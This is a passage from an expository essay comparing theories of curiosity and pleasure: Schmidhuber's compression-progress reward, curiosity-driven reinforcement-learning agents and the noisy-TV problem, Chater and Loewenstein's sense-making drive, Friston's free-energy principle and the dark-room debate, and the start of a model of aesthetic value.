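A system built on this principle stores everything it senses and does. A compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode this history, and each time it succeeds, the system generates a reward equal to the number of bits saved. A controller learns which actions lead to these rewards and chooses those it expects to save the most bits in future. Schmidhuber calculates that half of the brain's storage capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film of reasonable resolution. But people can't replay their lives like a film, so if human brains reward compression, they presumably test new ideas on a small and selective part of the past.

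Suppose a learner watches a single point that is either dark or light, and records 100 moments as 100 binary symbols. If the point is always dark and the learner already expects darkness, the record takes no bits. If the symbols are random, no code averages fewer than the 100 bits needed to write them all out. If dark and light alternate, a learner who has not noticed the pattern also needs 100 bits, but one who has can replace the record with a rule such as "dark, light, fifty times", which we can suppose takes 20 bits.

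| What the learner watches | Cost at first (bits) | Cost after learning (bits) | Total reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternating pattern | 100 | 20 | 80 |

If the learner notices the pattern gradually, its loss might fall from 100 to 90, then to 50, 22 and 20. The rewards would be 10, 40, 28 and 2, with none after that. On a fixed record, the rewards add up to the first loss minus the last, so maximising total progress is the same as maximising final fit. The two goals differ only when the learner can choose its data. A learner rewarded for fit would then choose darkness, while one rewarded for progress would choose the alternating pattern.

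Perlovsky also ties pleasure to a change in fit, so the two theories agree about the reward more than their vocabularies suggest. What Schmidhuber adds is the controller, which uses expected rewards to decide what to observe next. He also avoids the trouble that Perlovsky's $L$ has with new signals, where even a perfectly predicted one lowers the score. His reward compares the old compressor with the new one on the same history $h$, latest observation included:

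$$r=C(p_{\text{old}},h)-C(p_{\text{new}},h)$$

$C$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs. If a fulfilled expectation leaves the compressor unchanged, it adds equally to both terms, so the reward is zero.

### From error to improvement to information

Schmidhuber arrived at this reward in stages. His 1990 system rewarded prediction error, on the assumption that a large error means there is something to learn. This works for the alternating pattern, because the error disappears as the system learns. But the noise produces as much error on the thousandth viewing as on the first, so the system would end up watching noise.

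In 1991 he rewarded improvements in the predictor instead. A second network learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise pushes a predictor in all directions without changing it much in the long run, and the second network could learn this and steer the system away from noise. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point to a weakness in the measure. It compares the error on a situation just before and just after the system experiences it, and chance can easily disturb a comparison based on one experience. The measure also fails for a learner that memorises whatever it sees in one go, presumably because memorising a random event removes the error on that event and so looks like progress.

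Schmidhuber's 1995 reward was information gain, the KL divergence of the learner's new beliefs from its old ones, and he designed it for worlds that involve chance. Suppose a learner thinks a coin may land heads 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, and considers these equally likely. Its forecast for the next toss is a 50% chance of heads. The coin is fair, so after hundreds of tosses the forecast is still 50%. A reward for better forecasts would total zero, but the learner has found out that the coin is fair, and its information gain from start to finish is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. After that, more tosses add no information gain, however surprising each one is.

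Information gain counts any change in belief, including a change back to the learner's original belief. Suppose a learner has drawn a coin from the earlier bag of red and blue bent coins without seeing its colour. A head raises the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.28 bits. If a tail follows, the probability returns to 0.5, a gain of 0.32 bits. The learner has collected 0.60 bits of reward but knows no more about the coin than before. This does no harm when the learner is choosing what to observe, because the expected gain from an observation equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, which is the mutual information. It matters more if the gain is supposed to be a feeling, because people would then enjoy returning to their original belief.

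### Agents in front of a noisy television

Researchers kept using the 1990 reward despite its fault, and it works well in many settings. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no reward except the error in predicting the consequences of their own actions. Although the agents never saw the score during training, they scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on which image features they had to predict. One agent got through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

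Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging novelty to lead players onward. To test curiosity outside such games, they put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. The agent never found the reward without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach the reward every time. Then they added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the reward consistently.

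A better model of the television does not solve the problem. Even a perfect model of the bent coin has an average surprise of 0.72 bits per toss, so an agent rewarded for surprise can collect that reward for ever. Things that are predictable in principle can have the same effect if the agent can't learn to predict them. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that might keep running into a wall because it can't predict the bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall.

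One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a test in a world of small rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced the number of places visited by an agent rewarded for its full error, but hardly affected one that subtracted the irreducible part. However, noise can still attract the second agent until it has learned how noisy each thing is.

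### Robots that follow their own progress

The alternative is to reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction improves. Oudeyer and colleagues saw that a robot can't measure this by comparing its present error with its error a minute ago, because it could then earn rewards just by switching between activities. If it stopped trying to grip objects, the results of which it predicts badly, and stared at a wall, which it predicts well, its error would fall although it had learned nothing.

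Their system therefore measures progress separately for each kind of situation. It starts by treating all situations as one kind, and splits a kind in two when it has collected enough examples of it. Each kind has its own predictor and list of past errors. The progress for a kind is the fall in its average error over recent examples. The robot usually chooses an action that belongs to the kind with the most progress, but occasionally acts at random.

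One experiment rewarded a simulated two-wheeled robot for getting better at predicting its distance from a toy that responded to the robot's sounds. At some pitches the toy moved randomly. At others it jumped to the robot, which made the distance easy to predict. At the rest it stood still, so the distance depended in a complicated way on how the robot moved its wheels. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy pitches, then later moved on to the complicated ones. It rarely chose the random ones. Over 100 runs, it learned the complicated part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose all its actions at random.

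The team then put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, but had no information about which movement suited which toy. In a typical run, it spent a while looking around, then bit in all directions, bashed at nothing, and finally learned to bite and bash the right toys. Each real run took many hours, so the team built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of reliable biting in every run and of reliable bashing in 78% of them, but the full sequence, from looking to clumsy attempts to successful ones, appeared in only 34%. The resemblance to infants is suggestive but is weak evidence about them, because the mat offered few activities, and the simpler ones would probably come first under many other rules.

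*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) applied the idea to agents that learn from images. One network predicts the next image. A second predicts what the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the actual error after the update, both on a logarithmic scale. In front of a noisy television, both errors stay high and the difference shrinks to zero. The method takes much less computation than information gain, which requires a probability distribution over possible models.

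Hou and colleagues call their reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem does not guarantee that more information brings more reward. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of the same width everywhere, and shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that each is zero whenever the other is.

In a maze with 2,176 places to visit, their agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed random dots and 1,340 when one of its own actions triggered random pictures. Both were the best results among the methods tested. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from places already visited did slightly better than their agent, reaching 1,276. Their agent therefore reached more places with noise than without it, but noise is unlikely to help exploration, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

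The results for a simulated car in a valley show the trade-off more clearly. An extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. These are the results for five of the seven methods, averaged over five runs:

| What earns the reward | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) | Relative loss (%) |
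|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Distance from places already visited | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Prediction error | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but four of the six other methods explored more when there was no noise. Even with noise, its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain, because its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Plain prediction error guides exploration very well without noise but is nearly useless when noise is present.

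On Atari games, the agent came first in four of six comparisons. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are extremely rare, its internal reward faded as it ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when it entered a part of the game it had never seen. Interest should behave this way if it is the rate of change of fit. But Hou and colleagues describe exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open problem.

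### A drive to make sense of things

In *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*, Chater and Loewenstein (2016) propose a human drive based on the same idea of short descriptions. They first ask why making sense of the world should need a motive when perception does it automatically, a question Perlovsky passes over. They compare it with controlling body temperature. Sweating needs no motive, but when it is not enough, feeling hot makes a person open a window. Similarly, the mind automatically finds the best interpretation it can of the information it has, and the drive makes people seek more information. This is a better argument for a drive than the claim that recognising a chair requires one.

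They write $K$ for whatever a person is trying to explain at the moment and $B$ for the person's background knowledge. The cost of an explanation $e$ is its own length plus the length of the details it leaves over:

$$C(e,K\mid B)=C(e\mid B)+C(K\mid e,B)$$

The shorter the description, the more sense the person has made. Chater and Loewenstein print a row of broken black shapes that look meaningless until the reader learns that they are the first six letters of the alphabet, partly covered. The hint makes the description much shorter because the reader already knows what letters look like.

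Their account of pleasure differs from Schmidhuber's. People enjoy having made sense of something as well as making it, so a story a person has long understood can still please. People also care how well their lives are going, which Chater and Loewenstein call $V$. In its simplest form, the total utility of learning something new is

$$U_T=\alpha U_A+\beta V_R+\gamma S_R$$

where $U_A$ depends on the current levels of $V$ and of sense, and $V_R$ and $S_R$ are the changes in each. They assume that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Suppose the hint about the letters saves 80 bits, and then a reliable source reports that the shapes come from an ancient Egyptian tablet, which rules the letters out. If losses count double, the change in sense contributes +80 and then −160, so the person ends up worse off than if nobody had given the hint.

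The same assumption explains why people sometimes avoid information that would probably help them. New information can't lengthen the best description on average, though it can in a particular case. Suppose a scientist's next experiment has an 80% chance of shortening the description by 10 bits and a 20% chance of lengthening it by 25. The expected reduction is 3 bits. But if losses count double, the expected change in pleasure is 8 − 10 = −2, and the scientist may find a reason not to run the experiment.

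On this account, boredom depends on how much sense a person expects to make of a situation. Museum visitors are not bored by the blank wall between two paintings, because they expect nothing from it, and people who lie awake in the dark rarely complain of boredom. Darkness and noise yield no compression progress for anyone, so Schmidhuber's measure alone can't explain why the same lack of stimulation is dull in a waiting room but not in bed. However, the extra terms give the model so many adjustable parts that it can accommodate most behaviour after the fact, and Chater and Loewenstein do not estimate its three constants.

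With a drive of this kind, a creature doesn't have to work out how useful each piece of knowledge will be. Schmidhuber argues similarly that a sufficiently powerful machine learner would discover for itself when curiosity is useful, but that building curiosity in saves an enormous amount of computation when other rewards are rare. In *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein also treat the drive as innate, and think it underlies the accumulation of knowledge in general. But the drive can misfire. Chater and Loewenstein compare video games such as *Angry Birds* to junk food, because they give players a constant feeling of making sense of things without leaving them with anything useful.

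### What no compressor can find

No program can find the shortest description of every piece of data. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits could work out the length of the shortest description of any string of symbols. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with no description under 10,000 bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

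Schmidhuber's reward still works despite this result, because it only requires a shorter description than the last one. But the result does mean that a learner that finds no pattern in data can't, in general, be sure that the data are noise. The digits of π look random to a learner that tries to guess each digit from the few before it, although a short program generates them all. In 1997 Schmidhuber built a system that could search for such rules. Two programs bet against each other on the results of computations, and each profited by finding regularities the other had missed. Even so, a policy that makes an agent turn away from a noisy television will sometimes make it turn away from something like the digits of π.

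Progress is also hard to foresee. The simulated robot with the toy judged each kind of situation by its recent progress, but its error on the complicated pitches rose before it fell, so at first they seemed impossible to learn. Only its random actions let it discover that they weren't. The reward can also arrive long after the action that earned it, because a compressor may need a long time to find a better code, perhaps even during sleep. Testing each new compressor on the entire history also takes a lot of computation, and Schmidhuber leaves open when a system can measure its progress accurately with little computation.

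Perlovsky and colleagues grant that Schmidhuber's theory resembles the knowledge instinct in several respects, but they object that maximal compression is a narrower goal and leads to limited ideas about beauty. This objection has little mathematical support. Shortening the code is equivalent to raising $L$, except that the code must also describe the models, and Perlovsky includes a penalty for that too. A compressor that can use any program also covers more kinds of regularity than a set of bell curves. The objection is stronger for feelings. Schmidhuber excludes the beauty of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss, which he attributes to other kinds of reward. A short description can also be unwelcome. Chater and Loewenstein remark that a person might discover that their life can be described very compactly as an unbroken series of calamities.

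## Maximising model evidence: the free-energy account

A person whose life is a series of calamities can also try to change it. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposes that improving one's model and changing one's circumstances both serve to keep surprise low. He applies this free-energy principle to every living thing. A fish, for example, survives only in water within a narrow range of temperatures and salt levels. If we regard its body as a model in which those conditions are probable, then staying alive is the same as avoiding surprise.

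*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) describes three ways to lower surprise. A creature can act to change its sensations, reinterpret them, or acquire a different model through learning or, over generations, through evolution. A spectator who expects football but sees the players running round the edge of the pitch may conclude that it is an athletics meeting. Surprise here means how improbable the sensations are, not how astonished the creature feels. Somebody who sees a pink elephant in the room will be astonished, even though "pink elephant" may be the interpretation that makes their sensations least improbable.

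### Surprise, accuracy and complexity

A creature usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to add up the probability of its sensations under every possible cause. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate from its current beliefs:

$$F=\left\langle \log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}\right\rangle$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s$ is its hidden cause, $p$ is the creature's model, and $q(s)$ is its current belief about the cause. The angled brackets mark an average over that belief. The joint probability $p(o,s)$ equals $p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$, and substituting this gives

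$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)-\log_2 p(o)$$

The last term is the surprise. The KL divergence measures how far the creature's belief is from the one that Bayes' rule, the correct rule for updating probabilities, would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. But $p(o,s)$ also equals $p(o\mid s)\,p(s)$, which gives a second form:

$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)-\langle\log_2 p(o\mid s)\rangle$$

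*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes this form as complexity minus accuracy. Accuracy is the average log-likelihood of the observation. Complexity is how far the creature's belief has moved from its earlier belief $p(s)$, and including it discourages the creature from reading too much into a single observation.

The bag of bent coins shows the trade-off. Someone draws a coin without seeing its colour, and it lands heads. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 20%.

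| Belief that the coin is red | Complexity (bits) | Minus accuracy (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

Certainty that the coin is red explains the head best, but it adds a full bit of complexity. Free energy is lowest when the probability assigned to red is 0.8, the answer Bayes' rule gives. Its value there is 1 bit, which equals the surprise of a head.

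### Why this is not quite Perlovsky's measure

*Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) shows that negative free energy is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Perlovsky's $L$ is also a likelihood summed over the possible sources of each signal. If a model's parameters are fixed, the minimum free energy over all beliefs about those sources is exactly $-\log L$.

The two measures differ when there are parameters to learn. $L$ is calculated at one setting of the model's parameters. In the free-energy account, a creature can also hold beliefs about the parameters, and the complexity term then includes a penalty for those beliefs too. Free energy then approximates the model evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over all the parameter settings that the model allowed beforehand.

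Suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads. A model in which the coin is fair has nothing to adjust, and its surprise is 10 bits. A model with an adjustable chance of heads fits best at 0.6, where its surprise is 9.71 bits, so $L$ favours the adjustable model. But if that model initially treated every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the surprise calculated from its average likelihood is 11.17 bits, so the evidence favours the fair coin. With eight heads, the evidence would favour the adjustable model, whose surprise would be 8.95 bits compared with 10 for the fair coin.

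Perlovsky's penalty for parameters would also pick the fair coin after six heads, but he has to add it to $L$ as a separate rule. Averaging also prevents his runaway maximum. As a model shrinks onto one signal, the range of positions where it fits that signal shrinks just as fast, so the average stays finite with sensible priors. But the result depends on what the model allowed beforehand. If the adjustable model had allowed only chances of heads between 0.5 and 0.7, its surprise would be 9.81 bits, lower than the fair coin's.

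### The dark room

A creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would happen and it could predict everything. We have already seen that maximising likelihood favours a coin that always lands heads, and it would favour a life in the dark room for the same reason.

If low surprise is a creature's only aim, whatever makes it leave the dark room must do so by lowering surprise. Hunger would drive most animals out, but Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote the philosopher Colin Klein's point that predicting hunger is different from being moved by it. Lying in the dark, he could predict that he would get hungrier and then die. Exploring might improve a creature's predictions in the long run, but people also dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, and it is hard to believe that they do all this to predict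 better.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the model as well as the sensations. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of four lit views about 0.25. A moment of darkness has a surprise of 6.6 bits and a lit view 2 bits, so the creature reduces its surprise by 4.6 bits a moment by leaving the dark room. An animal that evolved in caves has a model that gives darkness a high probability, so it stays. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

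The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on giving darkness a probability of 0.01. A person who sleeps eight hours a night spends about a third of their life in the dark. If their model recorded only how often they see each thing, darkness would have a probability of 1/3 and each lit view 1/6, so darkness would be the least surprising sight, at 1.6 bits against 2.6. A better model would make darkness probable at night and light probable at noon, but the person could still learn to expect darkness at noon. Suppose the 0.01 comes from a tally of 100 past moments, one of them dark, and the creature keeps updating the tally. After 24 moments in the room, darkness is already more probable than any single lit view. After about a hundred, the creature's total surprise over the stay, in bits, is lower than it would have been over the same time among lit views. The reply therefore works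 only if the creature fails to learn from what it senses.

### Predictions that act like desires

A prediction that resists evidence and makes a creature act looks much like a desire. Sun and Firestone, who criticise predictive processing theories, use the example of thirst. On these theories, a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking water, and the mismatch with what they sense makes them drink. But they could remove the mismatch more easily by dropping the prediction. If the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" could not change, they would have to drink whenever they were thirsty, but people do give it up when the water is unsafe or they are fasting.

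Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, accept that these predictions are optimistic, and deny any essential difference between goals and beliefs. Predictions vary in precision, the confidence a creature places in them. Suppose an animal expects a blood-sugar level of 5 and senses a level of 4. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the sensation, the animal's combined estimate is 4.9, and most of the mismatch with its senses remains until it eats. If the sensation has nine times the precision of the expectation, the animal concludes that the level is 4.1 and has little reason to act. On this view, a hunger striker has temporarily given social expectations more precision than bodily ones, and a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics, then finds that she isn't, turns a goal back into an ordinary belief.

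In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer that a prediction counts as optimistic only because the creature already wants it to come true. They imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily expectation, and they doubt that anyone would stay. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the word "optimistic" for a different reason: an animal that belongs in the dark would be equally "optimistic" in seeking it out, though nobody would describe it that way.

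Pessimism is a harder case for the theory. People who predict that they will drink too much tonight may take less cash or ask their friends to watch them. But if confident predictions fulfil themselves, the forecast should make them drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues say action comes specifically from precise predictions about the body's own movements. This could explain why forecasting a market crash doesn't make anyone try to cause one, but lifting a glass is a bodily movement. They would have to show that the drinker's forecast differs from the predictions that move the arm, and that distinction would serve much the same purpose as the one between belief and desire.

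Klein also doubts that such a system would be fast enough. In *Predictive Processing* (2020), he imagines opening the front door and finding an elephant. If the brain passes only its errors upwards, and the signal shows only that a guess was wrong, the brain needs many rounds of guessing. A signal detailed enough to identify the elephant carries as much information as a description of it, so the brain might as well send the description. He grants that error signals work well for some tasks, such as controlling movement.

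Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) point out in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that a distribution over preferred states can be read as a reward put through an exponential function. Any ordinary set of desires can therefore enter the theory as a set of probabilities. This is convenient for building agents, but it means the aim of low surprise doesn't explain why a creature has one set of desires rather than another.

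### Acting to find out

Another reply to the dark room relies on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that a creature that wants to avoid surprise over a long future must first learn about the world, even if it is more surprised in the meantime. It should choose the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi)=-\langle\log_2\tilde p(o)\rangle-\big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big\rangle$$

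The distribution $\tilde p$ gives high probability to observations the creature prefers, so the first term is low when the plan leads to them. The second term is the expected information gain about hidden causes, and its minus sign means that more information makes a plan better. One bit of information counts exactly as much as one bit of preference, so if visiting a dark room raises the first term by 4.6 bits, the creature would go only if it expected to learn more than 4.6 bits there.

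A change of belief, however, increases ordinary free energy, through the complexity term, but decreases expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues trace this change of sign by extending ordinary free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way. They find that expected free energy equals the result minus the information gain. They argue that curiosity is therefore built into the definition of expected free energy and does not follow from minimising free energy. Yet Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also co-wrote the reply with Seth, which describes the information-seeking terms as arising naturally from the mathematics.

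The coin example shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose a creature has drawn a coin from the bag, doesn't know its colour, and likes heads and tails equally. It can toss the drawn coin, a fair coin, or a coin that always lands heads. Lower scores are better in the last three columns.

| Coin to toss | Information about the colour (bits) | Expected free energy | Ordinary free energy, extended to the future | Divergence from the preferred future |
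|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one from the bag | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| A fair one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One that always lands heads | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only expected free energy favours the informative coin. Millidge and colleagues say that ordinary free energy, extended to the future, discourages exploration because it penalises information. In this example it neither encourages nor discourages exploration, because tossing the coin from the bag improves accuracy by exactly as much as it adds to complexity. The last column shows their own proposal, in which an agent makes its predicted future match its preferred one. This avoids monotony but gives the informative and fair coins the same score, because it rewards noise as well as information.

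Friston has since derived expected free energy from the physics of paths. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) concludes that the most likely paths of a certain class of systems will look as if they maximise information gain while minimising cost. Nuijten and colleagues instead keep ordinary free energy as the objective and add "epistemic priors" to the model. One of these gives higher probability to combinations of state and observation that would teach the agent more about the model's parameters, and another favours states in which observations are easy to predict. Minimising ordinary free energy then yields expected free energy plus a complexity penalty. In simulations of a T-shaped maze, where a cue reveals which arm holds the reward, and of two other environments, the priors made agents seek information. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational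 Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to several groups of parameters and notes that proper planning needs a further correction.

This is simpler, because one objective now covers perception, learning and planning. But the epistemic priors encode an expectation of learning, just as the 0.01 encoded an expectation of light. So a creature that minimises free energy can be curious but doesn't have to be.

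Curiosity also fades once a creature knows its surroundings, because the information term is then close to zero, and only the creature's preferences can keep it out of the dark room. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. They also ask how far ahead a creature should look, since an account that allows any horizon from a day to a lifetime would fit almost any behaviour.

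### Pleasure as falling free energy

Preferences enter this account as probabilities, so pleasure needs a separate explanation. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, as the rate at which free energy falls:

$$\text{valence}=-\frac{dF}{dt}$$

They add the second derivative, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, to distinguish some basic emotions:

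| What free energy is doing | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Falling faster and faster | Hope |
| Falling more and more slowly | Happiness |
| Turning from a fall to a rise | Disappointment |
| Rising faster and faster | Fear |
| Rising more and more slowly | Unhappiness |
| Turning from a rise to a fall | Relief |

Stepping out of the dark room lowers surprise from 6.6 bits to 2, which should feel good. Staying in either the light or the dark is neutral, because only changes in free energy feel good or bad. A creature can't gain net pleasure by going in and out, since its pleasures and displeasures add up to its free energy at the start minus its free energy at the end.

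Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress differs because it compares an old and a new compressor on the same data. For Joffily and Coricelli, switching off a noisy television is pleasant even if the viewer has learned nothing. Their definition therefore covers both relief from confusion and the pleasure of learning, without distinguishing between them. They apply it to magic tricks and jokes, which they think people enjoy most at the moment of understanding, when surprise drops.

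They also propose that a creature should trust its old estimates less and learn faster when free energy rises, because the world may have changed. They simulated two agents watching a slot machine that paid a dollar or nothing. The chance of a payout was 50% for the first 100 trials, then switched between 90% and 10% every 20 trials for the next 120. The last 100 trials repeated the outcomes of the first 100. One agent explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. The other used a simpler model in which the chance of a payout never changed, but it became less certain of its estimate when free energy rose and more certain when free energy fell.

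Without the emotional adjustment, the simpler agent settled on 50% and missed every switch. With it, the agent tracked the machine much as the more elaborate agent did, using two hidden quantities instead of three. But for this to work, Joffily and Coricelli had to set a constant, which they interpret as mood, to a suitable negative value. The simulation suggests why evolution might have produced such a signal, but it can't show that the signal is felt as pleasure.

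Later versions change what the signal measures. Van de Cruys and colleagues compare progress with expectation, and suggest that people take up goals more readily when they are reducing error faster than they expected. *What is mood?* associates positive emotions with more precise predictions about the consequences of one's own actions, and negative emotions with a loss of precision and a sense of helplessness. On that version, a person in a smoke-filled room could feel better as soon as they were sure which door led out, even if the smoke was still just as thick.

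### Can anything count against it?

Friston, Thornton and Clark compare the free-energy principle with natural selection and call its circularity deliberate. For example, creatures that live in dark rooms can exist only if they can survive there. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) likewise describes the principle as almost tautological and compares it with the principle of least action in physics. Physicists can use least action to calculate a ball's path once they know the forces, but it isn't an instruction for throwing the ball. Seth and colleagues also regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

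Sun and Firestone find this a little too clever. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, which could explain any behaviour. "We predict that we won't stay in dark rooms" has the same defect. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the theory makes specific predictions once somebody specifies a creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations. That is fair, provided that researchers specify the expectations before observing the behaviour, since working backwards from the behaviour to the expectations doesn't test the theory.

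The physical derivation also has problems. It divides a system into an inside, an outside and a boundary called a Markov blanket. Anyone who knows the state of the boundary can learn nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. Friston argues that the inside will, on average, move as if it were inferring what lies outside. Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this confuses a statistician's tool for simplifying a model with a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane.

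In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the assumptions on linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest possible. The assumptions held only within a narrow range of settings, and required a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. They also found that a central step equates the change in a system's average state with the average of the changes in its states, and the two are not equal in general. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy in noisy permutation networks* (2026) describes such critiques as still under debate. It adds that a system's surprise can equal its minimised free energy without the system performing any inference, as the example of the marble in its bowl also suggested.

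Critics have become blunter. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argues that defenders retreat to metaphor when asked for a mechanism, then return to mechanisms when the metaphor is criticised. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the free-energy principle fundamentally unscientific. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (revised 2025), reject the charge that they mistake a model of living things for the things themselves. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still identifies the principle's generality as the main criticism.

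A milder exchange concerns what the principle describes. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that at a suitable scale we can describe the activity of neurons exactly as inference, just as an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff agrees in *Response to Karl Friston*, but says the description is exact only in an idealised model. He compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a hollow will rise to its original height on the other side, which is true only without friction. If he is right, the principle can be good physics without showing whether animals want to reduce their surprise.

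The particular objectives are easier to test than the principle. Seth and colleagues note that these objectives predict different behaviour, and the three coins are an example. An experimenter could test whether people prefer the coin from the bag to the fair one when neither heads nor tails wins them anything. If they had no preference, that would count against expected free energy as an account of curiosity, although someone could still save the principle by assuming that they had different priors.

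## Aesthetic value as present ease plus future learning

Expected free energy adds what a creature prefers to observe to what it expects to learn. In *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, Brielmann and Dayan (2022) use a similar sum to explain why people like some sights and sounds more than others. They propose that an experience is valuable partly because it is easy to take in now and partly because it prepares the senses for what they will meet later, and they think neither part is enough alone.

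### Why ease is not enough

Processing fluency is how easily a person perceives or understands something. In 2004 Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that the more fluently people process a thing, the more they like it. Their theory accounts for the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 after finding that people liked nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces more when they had seen them more often. It also accounts for people's tendency to prefer typical members of a category, which presumably match a stored prototype.

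Newer evidence comes from artificial neural networks. *Less is more* used a network trained to recognise objects to estimate how much energy the visual system would spend on each of 4,914 pictures. About 1,100 people rated how much they enjoyed looking at the pictures, and enjoyment fell as the estimated energy use rose. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* links beauty ratings of faces and paintings to sparse activity, in which only a few of a network's units respond. But both studies measure how economically a network processes a picture, which may not match how easy the picture feels to a person.

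Ease can't be the whole explanation, because a blank wall is easier to process than any painting. People get bored with things they know well, and often prefer patterns of intermediate complexity to the simplest ones. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* also raises the question of why some works appeal to viewers despite being ambiguous or even inscrutable.

### The two terms

Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, a set of slides, describe a stimulus $s(t)$ by its values on a number of features. The observer's "system state" $X(t)$ is an internal model, a bell curve that makes some feature values more probable than others. The immediate reward is the log-likelihood of the stimulus under this state:

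$$r(t)=\log p(s(t)\mid X(t))=k-\tfrac12\,(s-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the state, $\Sigma$ describes its spread, and $k$ is a constant. With one feature and a spread of 1, the reward is $k$ minus half the squared distance between the stimulus and the centre.

Each encounter also moves the centre some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the stimulus, on every feature $j$:

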